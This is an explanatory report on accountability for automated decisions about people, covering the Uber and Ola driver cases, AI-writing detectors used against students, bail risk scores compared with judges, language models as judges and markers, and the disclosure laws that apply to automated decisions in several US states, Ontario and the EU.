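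The court decided two linked cases on the same day, one of them against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers wanted to know about their fraud probability scores, their "earning profiles" and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. Both companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that trade secrets could justify withholding some information, but not all of it.

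Metikoš criticizes the court for limiting the right to decisions that software makes alone. He thinks the text of the GDPR allows a wider reading, and cites a 2020 decision by the Austrian data protection authority that adopted one. Oddly, the limit would let a driver whom nobody spoke to demand the factors and their weights, but not a driver who got a real interview, even if the interviewer relied heavily on the fraud score. The later SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap, because it treats a score as a decision when the score largely determines what a person then does.

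The drivers won but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in two drivers' cases. Uber had told them more about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing about the automated part. By then it owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU is the drivers' union that supported the case, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) gives the same figures.

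Regulators have since imposed much larger penalties. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority fined the company almost €825 million in August 2026 over automated account closures. The authority found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked or removed them for low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute decisions.

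### Students accused by AI detectors

A student accused of using AI usually learns that a detector gave her essay a percentage, which is easy to misread. A score of 80% on Turnitin, which many universities use, means that the software attributes about 80% of the text to AI, not that the student is 80% likely to have cheated. A plagiarism report identifies the source that the student supposedly copied, so she can compare the two texts. An AI detector's result comes with no such source, so neither she nor the panel that hears her case can check it.

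In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven early AI-text detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and phrases.

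Some newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial products and one open-source model on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. The best product, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, while the open-source model wrongly flagged a large share of the human texts. But the passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and résumés, so the results don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag work by students who write in a second language or use software to correct their grammar.

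A low error rate can still produce many false accusations, because most essays are honest. Let $p$ be the share of essays that AI wrote, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the share of human essays that it flags. The share of flagged essays that are innocent is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}.$$

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 850 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about one accused student in ten is innocent. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the same detector flags 170 AI essays and 98 human ones, and more than a third of the accused students are innocent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of innocent students accused in the first example falls from 90 to nine.

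The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays, and each flag were independent of the others, a student who handed in 40 honest essays would have about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the flags probably cluster, since whatever made one essay look artificial is likely to recur in the student's next one. Fewer students would then be accused, but some would be accused several times, and a panel might wrongly take the repetition as proof.

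A university can measure the false-positive rate for its own students by running the detector on essays submitted before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It should do this separately for students who write in a second language. If the university can't say how often its detector is wrong about people like the accused student, a panel cannot judge how much weight to give the result.

Courts have ruled differently in these cases. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts asked a federal court to block his punishment over a history project that Turnitin had flagged. They argued mainly that the school had no clear rule against what he had done. The court refused to block the punishment. The school had also relied on other evidence. The document's revision history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes on it, while most other students spent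 seven to nine hours, and the project cited books that did not exist.

A New York court reached the opposite result in *Newby v. Adelphi University* in early 2026. The university had found a first-year student guilty of misconduct after Turnitin flagged his essay, and he denied that AI had written it. The court held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record.

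Some universities have stopped using AI detectors even though no court ordered them to. Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, after calculating that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating.

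### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would have failed the test for scientific evidence at a trial. The Wisconsin court didn't consider this because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. At a federal trial, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output without an expert to explain it.

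Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by letting a court admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)", as Law360 quotes it. A party that wanted to use a secret score would then have to show that the scoring method was reliable. Loomis and the Houston teachers could not demand this when they first encountered their scores. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

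The proposal has stalled. The committee that drafts federal evidence rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also called it redundant. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned a small conference for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and more study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the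 wider project on AI rules.

Rule 707 has not been adopted and may never be. Even if federal courts adopted it, it would matter only once a dispute reached a federal trial. It would not cover sentencing or a university's misconduct panel, and most employers could go on using secret scores in their own decisions.

### Why some challenges succeeded

Northpointe and SAS both refused to reveal their methods, yet Loomis lost and the teachers defeated the district's attempt to end their case, so secrecy alone did not decide the outcomes. One difference was how clearly the score had affected the decision being challenged. Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Houston also called its score only one factor, but the teachers had the district's written target for removing people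 with low scores, and Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore it.

Authorities often say that a score was only one factor. The best way to test that claim is with evidence of how they used the score, such as how often an employer's managers rejected the software's recommendation. The drivers won partly because the court expected Uber to produce such evidence and Uber had none. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper, which is very hard when the only record is the judge's own account.

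The teachers and drivers also asked for something narrower than Loomis did. He argued that judges should never consider COMPAS at sentencing, so the court would have had to ban a tool the state had adopted for its whole prison and probation system to rule for him. Smith could protect the teachers without deciding whether value-added models work, and the Amsterdam court could order an explanation without deciding whether any driver had committed fraud.

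A student accused of using AI may be able to disprove the accusation with drafts or a revision history, because a detector's result concerns something that has already happened. Loomis could not do the same, because nobody could show at his sentencing that he would not commit another crime. A student who did write her essay has reason to keep her drafts, though the same records can also prove the accusation, as they did in Hingham.

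Houston's teachers and the drivers both did better than Loomis, and both had an organization supporting them. The teachers' union had more than 6,000 members and could pay for an expert to test the software and collect documents from many dismissals. The drivers had ADCU. But neither court found that a particular teacher's rating was wrong or that a particular driver was innocent of fraud, so a teacher or driver who wanted that finding would have needed another case.

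## The view that a human must decide, and the view that results should decide

Disclosure might be secondary even for the people being judged. If the Houston teachers had received every equation behind their ratings, one might still have wanted a person to decide, objecting that a formula had ended her career when nobody had watched her teach. Another might have accepted the formula as long as it gave the most accurate and consistent decisions.

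### Why some people want a human to decide

A person can consider facts that no form records. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into the result. A bail judge may likewise hear that a defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court, a fact that no risk score includes.

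A person can also show mercy. A head teacher may let a pupil off for cheating because the pupil's mother died last week, even though the rule has no exception for grief. A programmer could add that exception, but would have to think of it beforehand.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision, and on this view that person must have made it rather than merely signed it.

The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. They criticize the common argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement, because it overlooks these considerations. If they are right, a study that counts a judge's wrong predictions measures only part of how well she does her job.

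Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a different defense in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Unlike a juror, software could never become a defendant. This reason would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than people. It fits juries better than bail judges, because few bail judges expect to be jailed themselves.

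According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed giving a human reviewer the final say over important AI decisions.

### Huq's doubts

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a justification for this right and found none that worked in general. People choose the goal and the training data of every such system, so some human judgment always goes into it. He therefore took the right to mean having a person step in after the software has classified someone.

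That would have helped Catherine Taylor. But Huq points out that people whom the software had rightly refused would appeal too. He calls them Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer can't always tell them from the Catherines. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and 200 appeal, including 30 of the 50. A reviewer who gets 80% of appeals right will correct 24 mistakes but overturn 34 correct refusals, so total errors rise from 50 to 60. Review might still be worthwhile, because it reduces wrongful refusals from 50 to 26, and these may do more harm than wrongful grants. But Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals.

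His real example is federal sentencing, where American judges had to follow guidelines until 2005 that worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Huq doubts that judges were using their new freedom to respond to real differences between offenders, as a defender of human judgment could argue. One reason is that some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

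Huq gives mercy little weight because nobody is entitled to it. That seems too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who can grant one. Huq is more persuasive on dignity, since a welfare claimant who has to explain her failings to an impatient stranger may well prefer a machine.

Another complaint is that judging people by statistics fails to treat them as individuals. Huq sees no general objection to using statistics for predictions, since human forecasts rely on generalizations too. Using them to assign blame is harder to justify. If a university punished a student because most of her class had cheated, it would have punished her even if she had been honest, so the threat of punishment would give her no reason to be honest. Huq thinks this could rule out some uses of software, but it doesn't support a general right to a human decision.

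He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which means, at a minimum, that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the usual industry standards. Audits of whole systems would largely replace appeals. But he would leave decisions with an ethical element to people, and he thinks many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. His dispute with Solove and Matsumi is therefore narrower than it looks, since much of it is about which decisions are really predictions.

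### How much the human has to do

Those who want a human to decide also have to say how much of the deciding the human must do. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for rulings on unemployment benefits. Software would analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

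A referee who had held the hearing might be able to review the document in five minutes, but one who hadn't could barely skim the transcript in that time. Disagreeing with the document would also be more trouble than agreeing, because the referee would have to revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The referee could therefore sign it without giving the claimant's case any of the attention that human review was supposed to provide. Laws that require human review also face the problem of defining what counts as review.

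### The case for going by results

People who think results should decide begin by pointing out that human decisions are inconsistent. The economist Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that even the same judge varies from day to day. Having a human judge does little to help a defendant who goes to jail because that judge was strict and having a bad day. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

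Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, express the difference between software and a judge in two formulas:

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon).$$

The software's prediction $\hat{Y}_M$ depends only on recorded facts $X$, such as age and earlier arrests. The judge's prediction $\hat{Y}_H$ also depends on relevant facts $U$ that the software never receives, such as the sister's promise of a lift, and on distractions $\varepsilon$, such as tiredness or the defendant's manner. A judge will predict better than the software if $U$ improves her predictions more than $\varepsilon$ and her own inconsistency worsen them.

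Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions in New York City. They trained it to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The paper counts missed court dates as crime, and they make up most of the total, but violent crime fell too. The algorithm could also have reduced racial disparities while achieving these gains.

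The gains were possible because judges handled the riskiest defendants badly. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and jail low-risk ones accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it learned their usual habits and left out the day-to-day variation.

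### Why judges and algorithms are hard to compare

The first difficulty is that nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Researchers can't assume he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that the record leaves out.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because the court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because assignment is random, both see similar defendants. The researchers can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count the crimes that the other 80 committed. If the strict judge's 80 committed more, the algorithm chose better than she did. This comparison uses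 only actual outcomes. But even the most lenient judge would jail some defendants, and for them the researchers had to try a range of assumptions.

The second difficulty is that judges weigh more than risk. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted his behavior correctly and thought that jail would be too harsh. This was less of a problem in New York, where the law told judges to consider only risk when they set bail. Still, a judge might care far more about violence than about missed hearings, and would look mistaken in a study that counted both equally.

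Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same New York data by Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when he replaced the judges' decisions with an algorithm's in the kinds of cases where those mistakes occurred. Whether replacing all their decisions improved results depended on how one valued the outcomes. So the data support using an algorithm for some bail decisions more clearly than for all of them.

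Laboratory experiments avoid both difficulties but create others. In a typical experiment, members of the public read a short description of a defendant and predict whether he will reoffend. In one well-known study, they did about as well as COMPAS. But the researchers told them after each prediction whether it was right, and people predicted considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. The participants also got only the relevant facts that the software used, while a real judge has to pick them out of police reports and lawyers' arguments.

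### A deployed score that did worse than the judge

The algorithm in the New York study was a research model that no court was using. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that American courts use, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It turns nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history into three risk scores. Another formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit.

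The data cover 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, and come from a randomized trial of whether showing judges the score improves their decisions. In about half of the cases the judge did not see the score, so the researchers could compare the judge's own decisions with what the score would have recommended:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
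| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge set cash bail in 25% of these 943 cases, and following the score would have meant setting it in 36%. To see which was right, the researchers needed only the cases where the judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge released the defendant without cash bail, so the defendant's later behavior is known. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what the defendant would have done without it.

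This is often enough to rank the judge and the score. Suppose, for illustration, that 130 of the 195 committed no new crime. Following the score would then have added 130 needless bails. Even if none of the other 89 would have committed a new crime, following the score would have avoided only 89 of the judge's needless bails, for a net increase of at least 41. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a refined version of this reasoning that also draws on the other half of the trial.

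They found that the score alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge alone, and was not clearly better or worse at catching people who went on to commit crimes. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues also reported that the score made significantly more errors in total when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime. For new crimes of any kind, the result depended on how bad one considers needless bail compared with releasing someone who then commits a crime. The judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The score was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

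These results come from one county and from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They don't contradict the New York study, which tested different software in a different way. Kleinberg and colleagues held the amount of jailing or crime fixed, so they measured how well the algorithm identified risky people. The Wisconsin test evaluated the score's recommendations as given, including the cut-off for cash bail. A score can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often if officials set the cut-off too low.

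The PSA and similar tools don't rank people especially well, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who later offended and one who didn't, such a tool gives the offender the higher score about two times in three. Anyone who thinks results should decide ought to prefer the Dane County judge to the PSA score, at least if they care a good deal about needless bail.

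### Language models as judges and markers

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's facts about each defendant to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and chose needless bail more often. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had only the PSA's few facts, so this result is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

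Other researchers have compared language models with judges on invented cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the reverse was true of the judges. In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. It reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so 52% of the time.

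The second experiment favors the model, because the law supplied an answer and GPT-5 found it far more reliably than the judges did. The first is harder to interpret. If judges should treat like cases alike, their response to a sympathetic defendant was a bias, but someone who values mercy might think the judges were doing their job. The model's rulings can't show which view is right.

For essays, researchers usually report how often the software agrees with a human marker. In *Grading exams using large language models* (2025), Jonas Flodén compared ChatGPT with university teachers on 463 master's-level exam responses. ChatGPT gave the same grade as the teacher 30% of the time and a neighboring grade another 45%. He used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so current models may match teachers' grades much more closely.

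Human markers don't agree perfectly either. In 2018 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, estimated how likely students were to get the grade that senior examiners would have given. The probability was 96% for a mathematics qualification but only 52% for one in English language and literature. Ofqual's figures and Flodén's come from different exams and grading scales, so the gap between 52% and 30% doesn't measure how much worse ChatGPT was. But Ofqual's figures show that a model shouldn't have to match a teacher every time for a university to call it accurate.

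High agreement with examiners would also prove less than it seems to. Suppose each examiner's mark is the average that all qualified examiners would give the essay, plus random error, and that the marks of any two examiners have a correlation of 0.64. A program that gave each essay that average would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with a single examiner. It would agree with the examiners better than they agree with each other, just by predicting their average opinion. If examiners as a group undervalue unusual essays, the program would too.

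### Where results can settle the matter

The two views can be tested against each other when a later event shows whether a decision was right. Courts, for example, record whether released defendants come to court. Rearrest is a less reliable check, because it depends partly on how heavily the police patrol a neighborhood. An employer can see how well its new staff perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, just as a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have come back if released.

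No later event shows that an essay deserved 68 rather than 62. A university can check whether a marker gives the same essay the same mark twice, or changes the mark when it sees a different name. Such tests can disqualify a human or machine marker, but they can't show which of two consistent and unbiased markers is right about an original essay. Similarly, reoffending rates can test a judge's predictions, but they can't show whether a six-year sentence was too long for what the offender did.

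Even bail involves a choice that data can't make. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released, and let $\ell$ be how bad needless bail is compared with a release that leads to a crime. Releasing him then has an expected cost of $p$, and setting bail has an expected cost of $(1-p)\ell$. Bail is justified only if

$$p > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}.$$

Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would set bail when the risk exceeded 50%, while someone who thinks needless bail is three times as bad would wait until the risk reached 75%. Better predictions improve the estimate of $p$ but don't determine $\ell$. Fairness requires a similar choice. If two racial groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score generally can't make a high rating equally reliable for both groups and also have the same error rates for both, so somebody has to decide which matters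 more.

That somebody should be a person the public can hold to account, but a person doesn't have to make every decision. A county could choose $\ell$ openly and let software apply it. A student might prefer a consistent program to a tired lecturer when nobody can prove either right. The case for a human is strongest where the weighing has to vary from person to person, as in sentencing.

### What each view would still disclose

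A person who has a right to a human decision needs to know whether she got one. The authority would have to tell her who decided, what that person read or heard, and whether he saw the software's answer before he formed his own view. A Nevada claimant, for example, would benefit from knowing that the referee who signed her ruling never heard her speak and spent five minutes on it.

People who want the best results would care more about what the authority tells the public. They would want it to publish error rates for the software and for the humans the software replaces, measured on local cases and broken down by group, and to state how it weighs one kind of mistake against the other. A defendant might get no individual notice, but he would still need to see his record to correct false entries, since these make the results worse.

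Outsiders must be able to check such figures, which rules out the kind of secrecy that Northpointe and SAS insisted on. For risk scores, one of the most useful figures would be calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of the people rated at a 10% risk go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of these tools report it.

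## What disclosure laws require and whether institutions comply

Most disclosure laws require notice, and some also require reasons or a human review. Nearly all apply only when software played a large enough part in the decision. These laws mostly target employers, so in several places workers and job applicants have more of these rights on paper than students or defendants do.

The table compares nine laws that are already in force or due to apply by the end of 2027.

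| Law and start date | When it applies | What people learn, and when | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (July 2023) | Software substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion | Notice 10 business days before use, and a published bias audit | None | City agency; up to $1,500 per violation |
| Illinois, Public Act 103-0804 (January 2026) | Employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or terms of work | Notice of the use; state rules set the timing | None | State human rights department and courts |
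| Ontario, Working for Workers Four Act (January 2026) | AI screens, assesses or selects applicants; employers with 25 or more staff | A statement in the public job posting | None | Provincial employment standards officers |
| California, SB 524 (January 2026) | AI writes any part of a police report | A label in the report | Officer checks and signs | No penalty in the statute |
| EU, Platform Work Directive (2 December 2026) | Software monitors platform workers, or makes or supports decisions about them | Main criteria by the first working day; written reasons for serious decisions | On request, with a reply in two weeks | National authorities |
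| Colorado, SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Software "materially influences" a decision about work, education and other services | Public notice before use; its role within 30 days of a bad outcome | On request, where commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| California, SB 947 (July 2027) | Employer relies "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss | Written notice with the decision; a description of the data on request | Before the decision | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors; $500 per violation |
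| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 (October 2027) | Software is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision | Notice of the tool, its purpose and the data | Possibly an appeal | Attorney general only |
| EU, AI Act (December 2027 for these uses) | High-risk uses, including grading, hiring and court work | Notice of the use; an explanation on request | Oversight by trained staff | National regulators |

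### What "solely" and "primarily" trigger

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, pay or shifts. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must drop the output if the person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a written notice with the decision. None of these duties applies if the employer relies on the system less than primarily.

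The act does not define "solely" or "primarily." Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer for missing his targets. If the dismissal goes out automatically, the employer has relied solely on the software. If a manager first reads the recommendation, looks through the packer's last two appraisals and agrees, the employer could say that it relied primarily on the software and had a person corroborate the result. It could also say that the manager made up her own mind and the software only drew her attention to the file, in which case the employer owes the packer no notice. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, found the same gap in a 2025 bill, which gave "no clear guidance on what the tipping point is" between the two words.

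Corroboration may also be a weak check, because the act lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. In the delivery driver's case, a clerk recorded protected leave as absence, so a reviewer who compared her attendance score with the log would find that they matched. The reviewer might discover the mistake by speaking to her supervisor, but the act doesn't require this.

The act makes it easier for employees to prove some claims. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it met the act's requirements. As worded, this rule covers claims about sole reliance or missing corroboration, but not a claim that only the notice was missing. The employee also has to learn that a system existed, and an employer that denies relying primarily on it will not have sent her a notice.

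Earlier drafts gave workers more protection. The first attempt was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, one version of that bill required notice before use and barred employers from relying solely or primarily on software to dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips (2026) reports that Newsom called the advance notice overly burdensome, and that the new bill left it out.

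Legislators also narrowed the new bill. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the bill still covered "deactivation", app companies' term for closing a worker's account. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later removed deactivation from the main duties and changed "worker" to "employee", so a driver who is legally a contractor probably has no rights under the act. They had already removed workers' right to sue for damages. They also replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a "description" of it. That change could decide the delivery driver's case, because a copy would have shown the dates the company marked her absent, while a description might give only the total.

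### Colorado's broader trigger

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. According to National Law Review, the new law moves away from comprehensive risk assessment and toward transparency, notice and recourse. This shifts much of the work of finding faults from companies to the people they reject.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* imposes duties when a system's output materially influences a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool can meet this test even if a person makes the decision. The law firm ZwillGen thought a company might still avoid these duties if a reviewer examined every output alongside the relevant inputs and applied independent judgment.

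The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make that harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes them at length. If software scores, ranks or recommends a candidate and the decision-maker sees the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that it had a material influence. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently analyzed other substantial information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Decisions that went against the software also count as evidence. An employer can probably rebut the presumption if its manager interviews every candidate and also looks at the scores, but not if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

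This is close to the test that Uber failed in Amsterdam. It also gives employers a more direct reason than SB 947 does to keep a record of how they make decisions.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but with nearly the opposite trigger. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only decisions software makes without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Where the regulations apply, people get a detailed notice beforehand and usually either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human, with an exception for some hiring and admissions tools. Small companies are mostly exempt.

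The triggers produce different results for the same rejection. Suppose a recruiter sees that software gave an applicant 58 out of 100, reads her résumé for a minute and rejects her. In Colorado, the employer probably has to tell her what the software did. Under California's privacy regulations, the employer doesn't have to tell her anything if that minute counts as analysis, and SB 947 doesn't cover hiring. New York City's rules apply only if the score was the sole factor, outweighed every other factor, or was used to overrule the recruiter's own conclusion. In Ontario, a large enough employer should have mentioned AI in the job posting, however little the score mattered. The applicant can't work out which of these rights she has, because only the employer knows how the recruiter used the score.

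Colorado's law may not be enforced in January. Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The lawsuit began as a challenge to the earlier act, so the judge may have to consider how much of the case is still relevant.

### What people learn, and when

Ontario has the simplest duty. The Working for Workers Four Act, passed in 2024, requires employers that use AI to screen, assess or select applicants to say so in the job posting. Applicants can read this statement before they apply, but it doesn't have to name the product or say which of the three tasks the AI performs.

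Illinois law makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions without notice, and it also forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect. Workers can complain to the state's human rights department and eventually go to court, which workers in Colorado and Connecticut can't do over a missing notice. The Illinois statute requires notice to "an employee" but lists recruitment among the covered uses, so whether job applicants must also be notified depends on the state's rules.

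Connecticut will require more detail. Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-15 on 27 May 2026, and employers must begin disclosing on 1 October 2027, according to FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* (2026). The duty applies when software makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" in it, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The notice must give the technology's purpose and trade name, the categories and sources of personal data it analyzes, and a contact (Nixon Peabody, 2026). The trade name could help applicants identify employers that use the same software. In the Stanford hiring study, 156 employers used one vendor's algorithm, and applicants could compare their rejections only if they knew which employers those were. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*, the act also provides for explanations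 of adverse decisions, a right to correct data and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

Before a decision, a company in Colorado need only post a prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain how the person can get more information, correct her data and ask for a human review. According to Staney, the rules require the company to answer a request for more information within 15 days, confirm a request for review within 10 and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in that review.

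This would help the delivery driver if she worked in Colorado as an employee. She could correct the attendance record and ask for a reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and doesn't default to the software's answer. But she can't demand that the company correct a score, prediction or opinion, and the company has to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, while she can ask for the system's name, its version, and the types and sources of data it used, so she might have to make her case without knowing how much attendance counted.

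The EU's Platform Work Directive is the strongest of the nine for someone in her position. It covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. The company must tell them by their first working day the main criteria its software uses and how important each is. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review and must get a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the company must correct it or, where that isn't possible, compensate her.

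EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law. Where a country missed the deadline, drivers usually can't enforce the directive against a private company until a national law gives effect to it. Until then, they can use the GDPR, as the Uber and Ola drivers did.

### Schools, police reports and courts

Most of the American laws in the table do little for students. Colorado's act covers decisions about "education enrollment or an education opportunity", which should include admissions and perhaps expulsion, but it excludes classroom personalization and routine academic administration that doesn't materially influence such a decision. It also excludes tools used only to summarize, translate or draft information for human review. The act probably doesn't cover a mark on an ordinary essay, and it almost certainly doesn't cover an AI-drafted school report. A student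 at an American university therefore depends mainly on the university's own policy to learn whether AI helped mark her work.

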